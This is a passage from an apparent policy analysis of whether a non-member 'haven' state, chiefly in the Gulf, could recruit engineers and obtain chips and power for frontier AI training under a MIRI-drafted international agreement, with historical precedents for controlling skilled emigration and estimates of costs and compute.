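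**Residence.** LinkedIn's 2026 report on the UAE cites long-term visas as one reason people move there (summarised in Dayanand, 2026, *UAE jobs market shows renewed hiring momentum, LinkedIn report finds*). Such visas could appeal to Chinese and Indian engineers who work in the United States on temporary visas. Just under half of the researchers surveyed by Zwetsloot and colleagues said a country's immigration policies mattered to their choice, and respondents saw visa problems as a particular obstacle in the United States, Britain and Canada. A haven could go further and offer citizenship at little cost.

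**Belief in the project.** The staff who stayed at Thinking Machines Lab gave up fortunes for a company they had helped build, although some may have expected their shares to be worth more. A new laboratory in a haven could also offer shares, but they would be hard to sell if member states banned investment in it.

### The pay bill

A frontier-scale team of 150 people, each earning $10 million a year, would cost

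150 × $10 million = $1.5 billion a year

The six Gulf monarchies could easily afford this payroll. Alexander puts their capital outflows at $313 billion in 2024, so the payroll would be about 0.5% of what they invested abroad that year. Their sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion. At an assumed 5% annual return, the funds would earn $250 billion a year and could cover the payroll with just over two days' income. Abu Dhabi's own funds, with more than $1 trillion, would need about 11 days' income.

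The gap is smaller when pay is compared with the cost of chips. The chips for a 10^26 run cost about $1.2 billion, which is less than a year of pay would cost. For a 10^27 run, the chips would cost eight times as much as a year of pay.

Paying everyone $10 million would also be wasteful, since most of the team would be infrastructure engineers and newcomers. The table shows some alternatives.

| Team | Annual pay per person | Total per year | Share of Gulf capital outflows in 2024 |
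|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, for a run near the treaty limit | $1 million | $15 million | 0.005% |
| 150 people | $10 million | $1.5 billion | 0.5% |
| 10 leaders and 140 others | $100 million for leaders, $2 million for others | $1.28 billion | 0.4% |
| 150 people | $50 million | $7.5 billion | 2.4% |

In the third row, the ten leaders receive 78% of the money. A haven could pay them what Meta offered its most wanted recruits and still spend less than in the second row.

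Gulf money has limits. Saudi Arabia has hugely scaled back Neom, its planned desert city, according to Times Higher Education's *Middle East bets on AI research to strengthen its universities* (2026). Before the war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the UAE to run budget surpluses of $158 billion over five years. The IMF will have to revise that forecast, although higher oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off. Even so, the cost of pay on this scale would not stop a Gulf haven.

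### The war with Iran

Alexander finished the first draft of his paper in late February 2026 and listed access to talent among the Gulf's advantages in AI. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf, including data centres run by American companies. Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

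The attacks also changed construction plans. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its 5-gigawatt data centre project, one of the largest outside the United States (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, said in October that plans in the region had not changed (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026).

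The best figures on people come from BCG, by way of EconoTimes' *Global Skilled-Talent Mobility Rebounds 4.3% as Gulf Gains Slow* (2026). Between January and August 2026, the Gulf gained about 57,000 more highly skilled people than it lost, down from 109,000 a year earlier. Its retention ratio, which appears to be arrivals divided by departures, fell from 2.3 to 1.5. If that reading is right, the two sets of numbers together show roughly how many people came and went:

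| January to August | Arrivals | Departures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 193,000 | about 84,000 | 109,000 |
| 2026 | about 171,000 | about 114,000 | 57,000 |

Arrivals in the Gulf fell by about a tenth, while departures rose by about a third. These estimates are approximate because BCG rounds its ratios, but they suggest that the Gulf had more trouble keeping people than attracting them. The cause was probably regional, since BCG's *The Global Mobility of Highly Skilled Talent Rebounds 4.3%* (2026) reports that moves by highly skilled people rose worldwide in the year to June. Cuts to Saudi projects may explain part of the Gulf's decline. BCG's count covers all graduates, so AI engineers may have behaved differently.

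There have been signs of recovery since the spring. Dayanand reports that hiring and arrivals in the UAE were improving by June. Riyadh held its LEAP technology conference at the end of August (Al-Monitor, *LEAP's comeback*, 2026). In September, Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out AI computing, was setting up an office in Abu Dhabi (Khan, *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities*, 2026). That month LinkedIn found that 91% of professionals in the UAE planned to stay (TradeArabia, *91% UAE professionals 'plan to stay put in the country'*, 2026), though its survey would not have included people who had already left.

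None of these figures separates out the people who train large models. The closest evidence is that both Abu Dhabi developers kept working. MBZUAI released K2 Horizon in September, and TII launched three models in October. But small models need few people, and part of MBZUAI's team works in California, far from the missiles.

A haven's engineers might face a greater risk than Amazon's staff did, because the MIRI draft allows members to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort. Engineers who remember that Amazon's sites stayed offline for months would have to decide whether to bring their families to a country whose data centres are a declared target. A haven could bury or scatter its buildings and pay people more for the danger, but Singapore and Switzerland would not have to do so for ordinary research.

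### How an agreement would change the choice

Today an ambitious engineer gives up access to the largest clusters by moving to the Gulf. An agreement would reverse that. Under the MIRI draft, no team in a member state could use more compute in one training run than about 400 H100s provide in 90 days. A haven with 40,000 chips and 150 engineers would have about 270 chips per engineer. For someone like Brown, the haven might be the only place left to do the work he cared about.

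Engineers would not necessarily lose their jobs at home, because their companies would still need people to run existing models, cut costs and build products. Many would find this dull after frontier training, but high pay keeps a lot of people in dull jobs. If an agreement also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would, more of them would look for other work.

Moving could also be irreversible, because employers in member states might refuse to hire anyone who had done forbidden training. Suppose an engineer earns $2 million a year at home and expects to work for 20 more years. Leaving for good would cost $40 million in lost pay, ignoring interest and tax. A haven that paid $10 million a year would make up for that in four years. For a leader on $10 million a year, the loss would be $200 million, or $50 million a year over the same four years. Ten such leaders would cost $500 million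 a year, which a Gulf state could afford. A haven would find it much harder to compensate engineers for never working with former colleagues again, or for having relatives who are ashamed of their work.

How many engineers would feel that shame depends on why governments signed the agreement. Moving to a haven would look worse if they signed after an AI system had killed people than if they signed because of forecasts of harm. Some engineers would think the agreement was wrong, perhaps because it delayed new medicines or protected the leading companies, and might move to a haven on principle.

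The closest precedent is the collapse of Soviet weapons research, which left thousands of scientists with little money or work. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western research grants were significantly less willing. Those who would consider such a move might not make it, but the survey shows that a taboo does not deter everyone.

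If 20% of Luan's 150 leaders would consider moving to a haven, the haven would have 30 candidates for the ten posts it most needs to fill. Frontier engineers are much richer than Russian scientists were, so 5% may be a better guess, which would leave seven or eight candidates. In either case, a haven that needed only two experienced leaders could probably find them, but one that wanted all ten might fail even if nobody tried to stop the leaders from leaving.

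## Could home states stop their engineers from going?

Most of the engineers a haven would need are citizens or residents of states that would probably join an agreement. Governments have often tried to control what skilled people do for foreign employers. These rules have worked well on companies and on people with a lot to lose at home, but much less well on small groups that another state was willing to pay and protect.

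### American staff in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. From 12 October, the rules also required "US persons" to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if none of the equipment or know-how was American. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and American companies. Wilfully breaking US export controls can lead to 20 years in prison.

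Companies obeyed within days. The American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of whom now had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, kept his job. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese, while earlier reports had listed him as American.

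The rule also applied to people it wasn't aimed at. In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, including ASML's American staff.

It is harder to say how much the loss of American staff slowed China down. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip of a kind the 2022 rules were meant to prevent. But those rules also restricted equipment, so the effect of losing staff can't be isolated.

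A similar rule against forbidden AI training could apply to an American citizen in Abu Dhabi, and it would probably make any large company withdraw its staff. A haven would then lose its vendors' engineers, such as the AWS staff who helped TII scale up Falcon. The rule would have less effect on someone who had already decided to leave an American employer and accept a new passport.

### Former intelligence staff in Abu Dhabi

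The Emirates have already hired Americans whose skills Washington wanted to control. In Project Raven, more than a dozen former US intelligence staff helped the Emirati government hack the phones and computers of dissidents, journalists and foreign officials. They first worked for CyberPoint, an American contractor with US government licences. Around the start of 2016 the Emirates moved the work to DarkMatter, a company in Abu Dhabi. Some of the Americans moved with it for higher pay and continued the work without a licence.

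Reuters exposed the project in January 2019 with help from Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who had left the project after learning that it also spied on Americans. In September 2021 three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay $1.685 million between them to avoid prosecution under export-control and hacking laws. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on their future work. ExpressVPN, a privacy company, kept Gericke on as its chief information officer.

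Congress tightened the law in March 2022. People who leave certain sensitive intelligence posts may not work for a foreign government for 30 months.

By then, six years had passed since the Americans moved to DarkMatter, and a haven could finish several training runs in that time. The fines were also small for frontier AI engineers. The largest, Baier's $750,000, is about four weeks' pay for an engineer who earns $10 million a year. The 2022 law covers only people who have held intelligence posts. Few AI engineers have, so the United States would need a new law to cover most of them.

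### China's limits on travel

China controls where people go as well as what they do. In March 2026 officials summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of the AI-agent company Manus, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore, and Meta had bought Manus for $2 billion in 2025. The officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). China then blocked the purchase, and by August Manus was independent again, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026). Living in Singapore did not protect the founders because they returned to China when summoned.

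Travel controls on researchers at private companies began at DeepSeek early in 2026. By May, other companies were also asking top engineers to hand in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. People the government considered strategically important needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of that story, notes that the restriction is not a complete ban and that it is unclear how many families it covers. Officials plan to add more people over time.

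All of this rests on anonymous sources, and the published law is narrower. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced a regulation that took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, ministries may stop a citizen from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows that the article limits exit bans for some other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security.

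Song and Guan, lawyers who analysed the regulation for the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it as applying only to people who have committed a violation, so an exit ban could not be based on someone's occupation or employer alone. The reported approvals go further, since officials seem to choose people for their importance. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

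China has also tightened its rules on companies that invest abroad. The new regulation took effect on 1 July, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). It mentions work in other countries and cross-border technical guidance and training, according to Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026). If China applied those provisions strictly, it could stop a company from lending a whole team to a haven, as LightOn did with TII.

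Nobody has published figures on whether the travel limits keep people in China. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests they could have the opposite effect. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that researchers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. The limits could also discourage Chinese engineers abroad from returning. Most of the DeepSeek contributors who had worked or studied in the United States are now in China, but they went back when it was easier to leave again.

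### Rocket engineers in Egypt

Around 1960 Egypt began hiring West German engineers to build rockets that could reach Israel. Several, including Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, came from a research institute in Stuttgart. The institute's director, Eugen Sänger, stopped working for Egypt in 1961 under pressure from the West German government, but his colleagues carried on. Egypt test-fired its first rockets in July 1962.

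Israel responded with violence. Heinz Krug, who ran a company in Munich that supplied the project, disappeared that September. In November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at the rocket factory. The campaign became a scandal in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened Goercke's daughter to make him come home. The head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, resigned soon afterwards.

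West German politicians debated a law to stop engineers from doing weapons work abroad, but never passed one. Instead, the government and German companies offered the engineers good jobs at home. Egypt was also short of money and had no working guidance system for its rockets. By the mid-1960s most of the Germans had left, and Egypt never got the accurate missile it wanted.

The case is encouraging for states that want to bring their engineers back, though several things happened at once and it is impossible to say which mattered most. Job offers at home probably helped more than the threats, which ended in scandal, and the offers did not require a new law. But a Gulf haven would be much richer than Nasser's Egypt, and its engineers would already know how to do the work.

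### ASML's former engineers in Shenzhen

In December 2025 a Reuters investigation described a secret project in Shenzhen to copy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and are made only by ASML. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

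Many of the recruits were Chinese-born, and some had recently retired from ASML. China offered signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. It gave some recruits identity cards in false names, and let some who had become foreign citizens also hold Chinese passports, although Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality.

The Netherlands had few ways to respond. European privacy law limits how closely ASML can track people who have left. In 2019, ASML had won an $845 million judgment for trade secret theft against XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, but XTAL went bankrupt and its founder continued in business in Beijing.

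Unlike Egypt, China had money, a large industry to supply parts, and recruits who could feel at home there. A Gulf haven would have the money, but it would be a foreign country to most engineers. The bonuses were tiny compared with AI pay, which suggests that attachment to a country or a project can matter more than money.

### What the MIRI draft would ask of members

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement whose members would ban research that moves AI materially closer to superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Examples include much more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. A technical body would decide which restricted work members must prohibit and which they need only monitor. Members could not fund, host,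 teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it.

Each member would have an agency keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, explain the rules to them and impose penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research before the ban, while each researcher's home state watched for misconduct. They could also track where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A government that checked employment records would at least notice if several members of one company's pretraining team resigned in the same month.

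These measures differ from an exit ban. The draft obliges each member to prevent prohibited research "within its jurisdiction", and an engineer who has moved to a haven is on another state's territory. Members could largely address this by extending the research ban to their citizens abroad, as the United States did for chipmaking in 2022. But an engineer could escape that rule by giving up their citizenship, and the haven would be unlikely to extradite anyone.

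**Whistleblowers.** Members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and their family. Contracts that forbade such reports would be void, and members would offer whistleblowers asylum and safe travel documents. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblowing and interviews are likely to work, and both have strong precedents. Scher also suggests paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

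Whistleblowers are most useful against secret projects, but members would also want to know how far a haven that trained openly had got. An engineer who regretted moving could tell them in exchange for a way home. Harsh penalties for moving would conflict with that offer, because they would deter engineers from going but also give those already there more reason to stay. Promising immunity to returnees who gave useful information would ease the conflict.

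Scher also lists sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a forbidden project. These might deter people even if they caught few, because an engineer who received a genuine offer could not be sure it wasn't a sting.

Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1 to 10% of its earlier level once the work is a crime. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. He reasons, sensibly, that most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would probably become stigmatized.

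A haven weakens two of these reasons, because the work is legal there and a government pays for it. The guess is also less reassuring when expressed as a number of people. If effort fell in proportion to staff, 1 to 10% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would be 50 to 500 people. They could do little if they were scattered among many employers and short of chips, but the upper end of that range would be enough for a frontier-scale team if they were all in one haven.

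### Where controls would leak

**Remote work.** An engineer in Paris could run a cluster in the Gulf without leaving home. Scher and colleagues wrote their list of forbidden assistance to cover cases where a company in one country hires someone in a second to remotely operate chips in a third. If all three states were members, each would have to stop its part. If the chips were in a haven, the other two could still act. Police could reach the engineer, which makes remote work riskier for the engineer than moving. Remote work would still be hard to detect, because logging in to a distant cluster looks much like ordinary software work. Scher and colleagues also list monitoring software for the work devices of high-risk researchers, but someone working secretly for a haven would use another computer.

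**Dual nationals.** Many frontier engineers were born in one country and work in another. An American rule would cover an engineer with both American and French citizenship, but that engineer could renounce the American citizenship and keep the French one. Someone with only one nationality could get a second from the haven. The United States can revoke passports, and in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld its revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had been exposing American agents from abroad. Agee kept travelling on passports from Grenada and later Nicaragua.

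**People from outside the agreement.** Members could not regulate a haven's citizens within the haven, and the haven could also recruit from other states that had not signed. If nearly every state joined the agreement, as Scher and colleagues expect, few people outside it would have frontier experience. But a haven could still train new engineers itself. Members would stop their universities from teaching prohibited methods, but much teaching material is already public.

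The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right by law when necessary for reasons such as national security. The United States is a party to the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. Democratic members could probably defend a narrow ban on taking part in forbidden training more easily than a travel ban on everyone able to do it. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression or excessive surveillance. A treaty could add to that risk if it gave China a further reason to hold its researchers' passports.

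Even strong controls might fail because a haven needs so few people. The table shows how many engineers could still go if 5% or 20% were willing, as guessed earlier, and home states stopped nine in ten of them.

| Share willing to go | Share of those whom home states stop | Left from 150 leaders | Left from 5,000 technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 30 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 3 | 100 |
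| 5% | none | 7 or 8 | 250 |
| 5% | 90% | about 1 | 25 |

Controls that stopped 90% of the engineers who would otherwise go would therefore make it very hard to staff a frontier-scale run with 150 people and ten leaders, but would barely hinder a run near the treaty limit, which needs 15 or 20 people. The 90% figure is an assumption. The American rule of 2022 probably did better than that among staff of Western companies, and the Dutch did much worse with retired ASML engineers.

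Home states could also pay people to stay. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying each of Luan's 150 leaders $10 million would cost $1.5 billion a year, as much as a haven might pay a team of 150. Member states would have to pay all of them because they could not tell who was tempted to leave, whereas the haven would pay only those who came. The sum is small for a coalition that included the United States and China, and states would not have to take away anyone's passport.

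Members would need these measures in place before the agreement took effect. Negotiations would probably last months or years, and an engineer who expected a ban could move abroad while it was still legal. A law that covered citizens abroad would still apply to engineers who left early, but a travel ban would come too late to stop them.

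## Is talent a tighter limit for havens than chips or power?

Controls on engineers matter most if a haven's main shortage is engineers, since a haven short of chips or power would gain much less from hiring them. The Gulf is a good place to compare the three inputs because it has plenty of money and power, the United States has recently let it buy far more chips, and its model-building teams are still small.

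### One run in numbers

Suppose a haven wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Its cluster must sustain

10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that, roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3, the run needs about 32,000 of them. At the MIRI draft's price of $31,250 each, they cost $1 billion.

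Training at a third of the rated speed, as in the hardware comparison near the start, takes 40,000 chips. The better team therefore saves 8,000 chips, or $250 million, enough to pay 25 engineers $10 million each for a year. At 10^27 FLOP the same improvement saves $2.5 billion, so good engineers are worth more to an employer with more chips.

The run needs between 45 and 54 megawatts. The lower figure is based on the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The higher one is based on Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that an H100 draws up to 1.7 kilowatts at its peak, including supporting hardware and cooling, and a data centre has to be able to supply that peak.

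Experiments also need compute, but developers don't publish how much. OpenAI's research spending suggests that a company looking for new methods uses several times as much compute on experiments as on its final run. A haven that copied published designs would need less. The table assumes that it uses as much compute on experiments as on the final run, and does both at once.

| Run | H100s for the run | Cost of chips | Peak power | Chips with experiments |
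|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | $10 million | 0.5 MW | 640 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion | 54 MW | 64,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $10 billion | 540 MW | 640,000 |

The last row is slightly above GPT-6 Astra, the largest run of 2026 with a public estimate. A haven could also avoid buying the extra chips by running its experiments and then its final run on the same cluster, which would add three months.

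Newer chips reduce these counts. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100 and H200, each do roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100 at the same precision. A 10^27 run would take about 130,000 of them.

### Chips, power and people on the same measures

The next table compares what a haven would need for the 10^26 run.

| | Chips | Power | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 32,000 H100s, or 64,000 with experiments | 54 MW, or 109 MW with experiments | About 150, including perhaps ten leaders |
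| Cost | $1 billion to $2 billion | Roughly $400 million to $800 million for equipment | $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion a year |
| Time to obtain | Months, if a supplier is allowed to sell | 4 to 12 months for the building, 3 to 5 years if it needs a new power station | About two years to reach the frontier, even with experienced founders |
| Who can deny it | The United States, almost alone | Nobody, short of an attack | Home states, with many leaks |
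| What can replace it | Longer runs, older chips, better algorithms | On-site gas or solar plants | Extra chips, AI agents, published methods |

The equipment cost comes from Epoch AI's expectation that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training cluster will cost about 40% as much as its chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that chips account for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for a quarter to half. These estimates spread the cost of hardware over time, since a developer keeps its chips for several models but pays its staff every year. Staff look cheap when compared with the full price of the chips for a very large run.

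The time row matters more than the cost row for a rich state, since a haven has to wait for whichever input takes longest. Clancy and Naugle (2026) modelled this in *AI Sovereignty* with a diagram of causes and effects. When demand for an input exceeds supply, a country invests in more of it, but the new supply arrives after a delay that differs by input. A country with a strong supply of chips can therefore keep going until it runs out of electricity or cooling water. A country can also build a skilled workforce, slowly and at high cost, or recruit one abroad. An adversary would choose which input to attack. The model contains no numbers, so it doesn't show which input would run out first in a particular country.

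### Gulf data centres

The Gulf had little computing power for AI until recently. Alexander cites a count of about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity installed or under construction across the region at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of it.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, controls the company. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to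 start up in 2026.

Even that first 200 megawatts would be a serious training site. If each Blackwell chip takes 2 kilowatts including cooling, the site could power 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they would finish a 10^27-operation training run in under four months.

Power would not limit such a run. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, which implies that demand is about 20 gigawatts. A 10^26 run would use about 0.3% of that demand and a 10^27 run less than 3%. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that power would limit the growth of training runs in the United States before chip manufacturing did. The Gulf might meet the same limit if it filled the whole campus, but Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could train models with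 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A haven would need less power than that to match the largest runs of 2026.

Following the Iranian attacks, the UAE will probably spread most of the campus across the country, and officials have considered putting some facilities underground or inside mountains, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Scattering the chips would protect them but make them harder to use for a single training run, as SpaceX found at Memphis, so a haven that dispersed its chips would need better engineers than one that kept them together.

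Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller. Its national AI company, Humain, is aiming for 2.2 gigawatts and plans to invest more than $100 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who note that it may not deliver. Qatar launched its own AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025.

American plans are larger still. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this one site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, about 16 times what the 10^27 run above needs. Unless an agreement froze the frontier, the Gulf would have to keep building to stay near it.

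### The terms on which the Gulf gets its chips

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That many chips would give G42 about 27 times the computing power of the cluster that trained MBZUAI's K2-V2. If G42 used them all for one 90-day run, it could train a model with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

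In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out who may now receive advanced chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and the cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
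| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Licence needed, but the department intends to approve it |
| State-owned companies, agencies' contractors and grantees, and everyone else | Licence needed, unless the department adds them to the list |

The rule sets no cap on the number of chips. It covers only the UAE, so Humain still needs licences.

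Neither of Abu Dhabi's model developers, TII and MBZUAI, is on the list. Both rely on government money, and their freedom to buy chips may depend on whether the department treats them as agencies or as grantees. They can apply to join the list, and the department must decide within 30 days.

The rule does not limit whom the approved companies may employ. Its closest provision concerns controlled technology, which under American law can count as exported when a company shares it with a foreign employee. The rule makes such sharing easier for UAE nationals, but this would affect few model engineers, since training a model on a chip doesn't require access to the chip's design. The "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that came with the November 2025 approvals could still include limits on staff. In January, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*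 (2026) discussed making those requirements public.

The April 2027 deadline would bring most of the chips under American control. G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on that date unless they have become American companies or the department renews it. G42 is already considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. If both companies became American and an agreement included the United States, every company on the list would have to obey the limits on training. Of the recipients, only the UAE's own agencies could then use their chips for a haven.

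*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) criticises the July rule for leaving unclear what the United States got in return. The United States may have gained leverage, because the UAE had already agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology, which leaves it with one main supplier.

### The argument that talent binds

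Woodward and Rogoyski come closest to arguing that talent is the tightest limit. They write that keeping pace with the leaders takes the accumulated know-how of the frontier laboratories, "which money alone does not buy". They also think a state starting with little capability can't hire a research workforce on a national scale. But they list skill beside money and power without ranking it above them.

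The Gulf seems to support the view that talent is the tighter limit. Abu Dhabi has had money and electricity all along, and the United States has agreed to sell it chips, but neither of its developers has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

However, the UAE has not had the chips for long. G42 received its first large allowance 13 months ago, and the first part of Stargate UAE was only due this year. xAI had an experienced team and a cluster already running, and it took seven months from starting to train in Memphis to releasing Grok 3. An equally good team in Abu Dhabi would have had little time to finish a model by now.

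The chips also went to organisations that were not trying to train a frontier model. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will connect government agencies and companies to the world's most advanced models, which means running models that others have trained. MBZUAI, which trains its own models, used at most several thousand H200s per run. Abu Dhabi's best model-building team has not yet trained a model on the emirate's biggest cluster.

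Other regions don't isolate the effect of talent either. China has engineers, money and power, but American controls limit its access to chips, and none of its companies is known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. European countries have good engineers and mostly easier access to chips than China. Yet the EU is still planning its first "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Europe's experience suggests that talent is not enough without concentrated money and cheap power. Testing whether talent is the limit would require a place with everything except engineers, and the UAE has only begun to resemble one in the past year.

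The best evidence that talent is the tighter limit comes from the United States, where xAI's owner thought the company had fallen behind even though it had built the world's largest cluster. xAI was plainly shorter of people good enough to lead the field than of chips. But a haven may not need to lead, because AI built there could be useful to its government while still slightly behind.

### The argument that chips bind

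Scher and colleagues built the MIRI draft on the view that chips are the best place to stop a developer, although its limits on research suggest they don't think chip controls are enough by themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski say a lot about know-how, but they also support the focus on chips. They point out that even the UAE's chips, and much of its hardware expertise, are still American, and they cite the Center for a New American Security's finding that about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

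Chips are easier to keep from a haven than engineers are, because so few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, factories in Taiwan produce them, and the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with its technology. A government can cut off a haven's chip supply by dealing with a handful of firms, but to stop engineers from moving there it would have to watch thousands of people.

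The US government can also act quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule tightening chip controls, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Four months earlier it had loosened the terms for the UAE without first consulting the public, and it could reverse that change in the same way.

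The November rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides such companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips could train a model with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, not far above the MIRI draft's limit. Governments would need controls at about this scale to enforce that limit, and the United States now has one.

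The rule is weaker on chips that have already arrived. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before November have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is hard for Washington to take back chips that are running in another country, so chip controls slow a haven's growth much more than they reduce what it already has.

There are two more objections. Chinese companies have built strong models despite the controls, partly because good engineers got more out of fewer chips. Suppliers must also be willing to withhold chips, and the United States is now helping the Gulf buy them.

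Today, without an agreement, a rich Gulf state can get chips in months but needs years to build an experienced team, so talent is the tighter limit. If the United States enforced an agreement, the same state could buy almost no additional chips, while home states would still lose some of their engineers. Chips would then be the tighter limit for a haven that wanted to train at the frontier.

### A haven that can still buy chips

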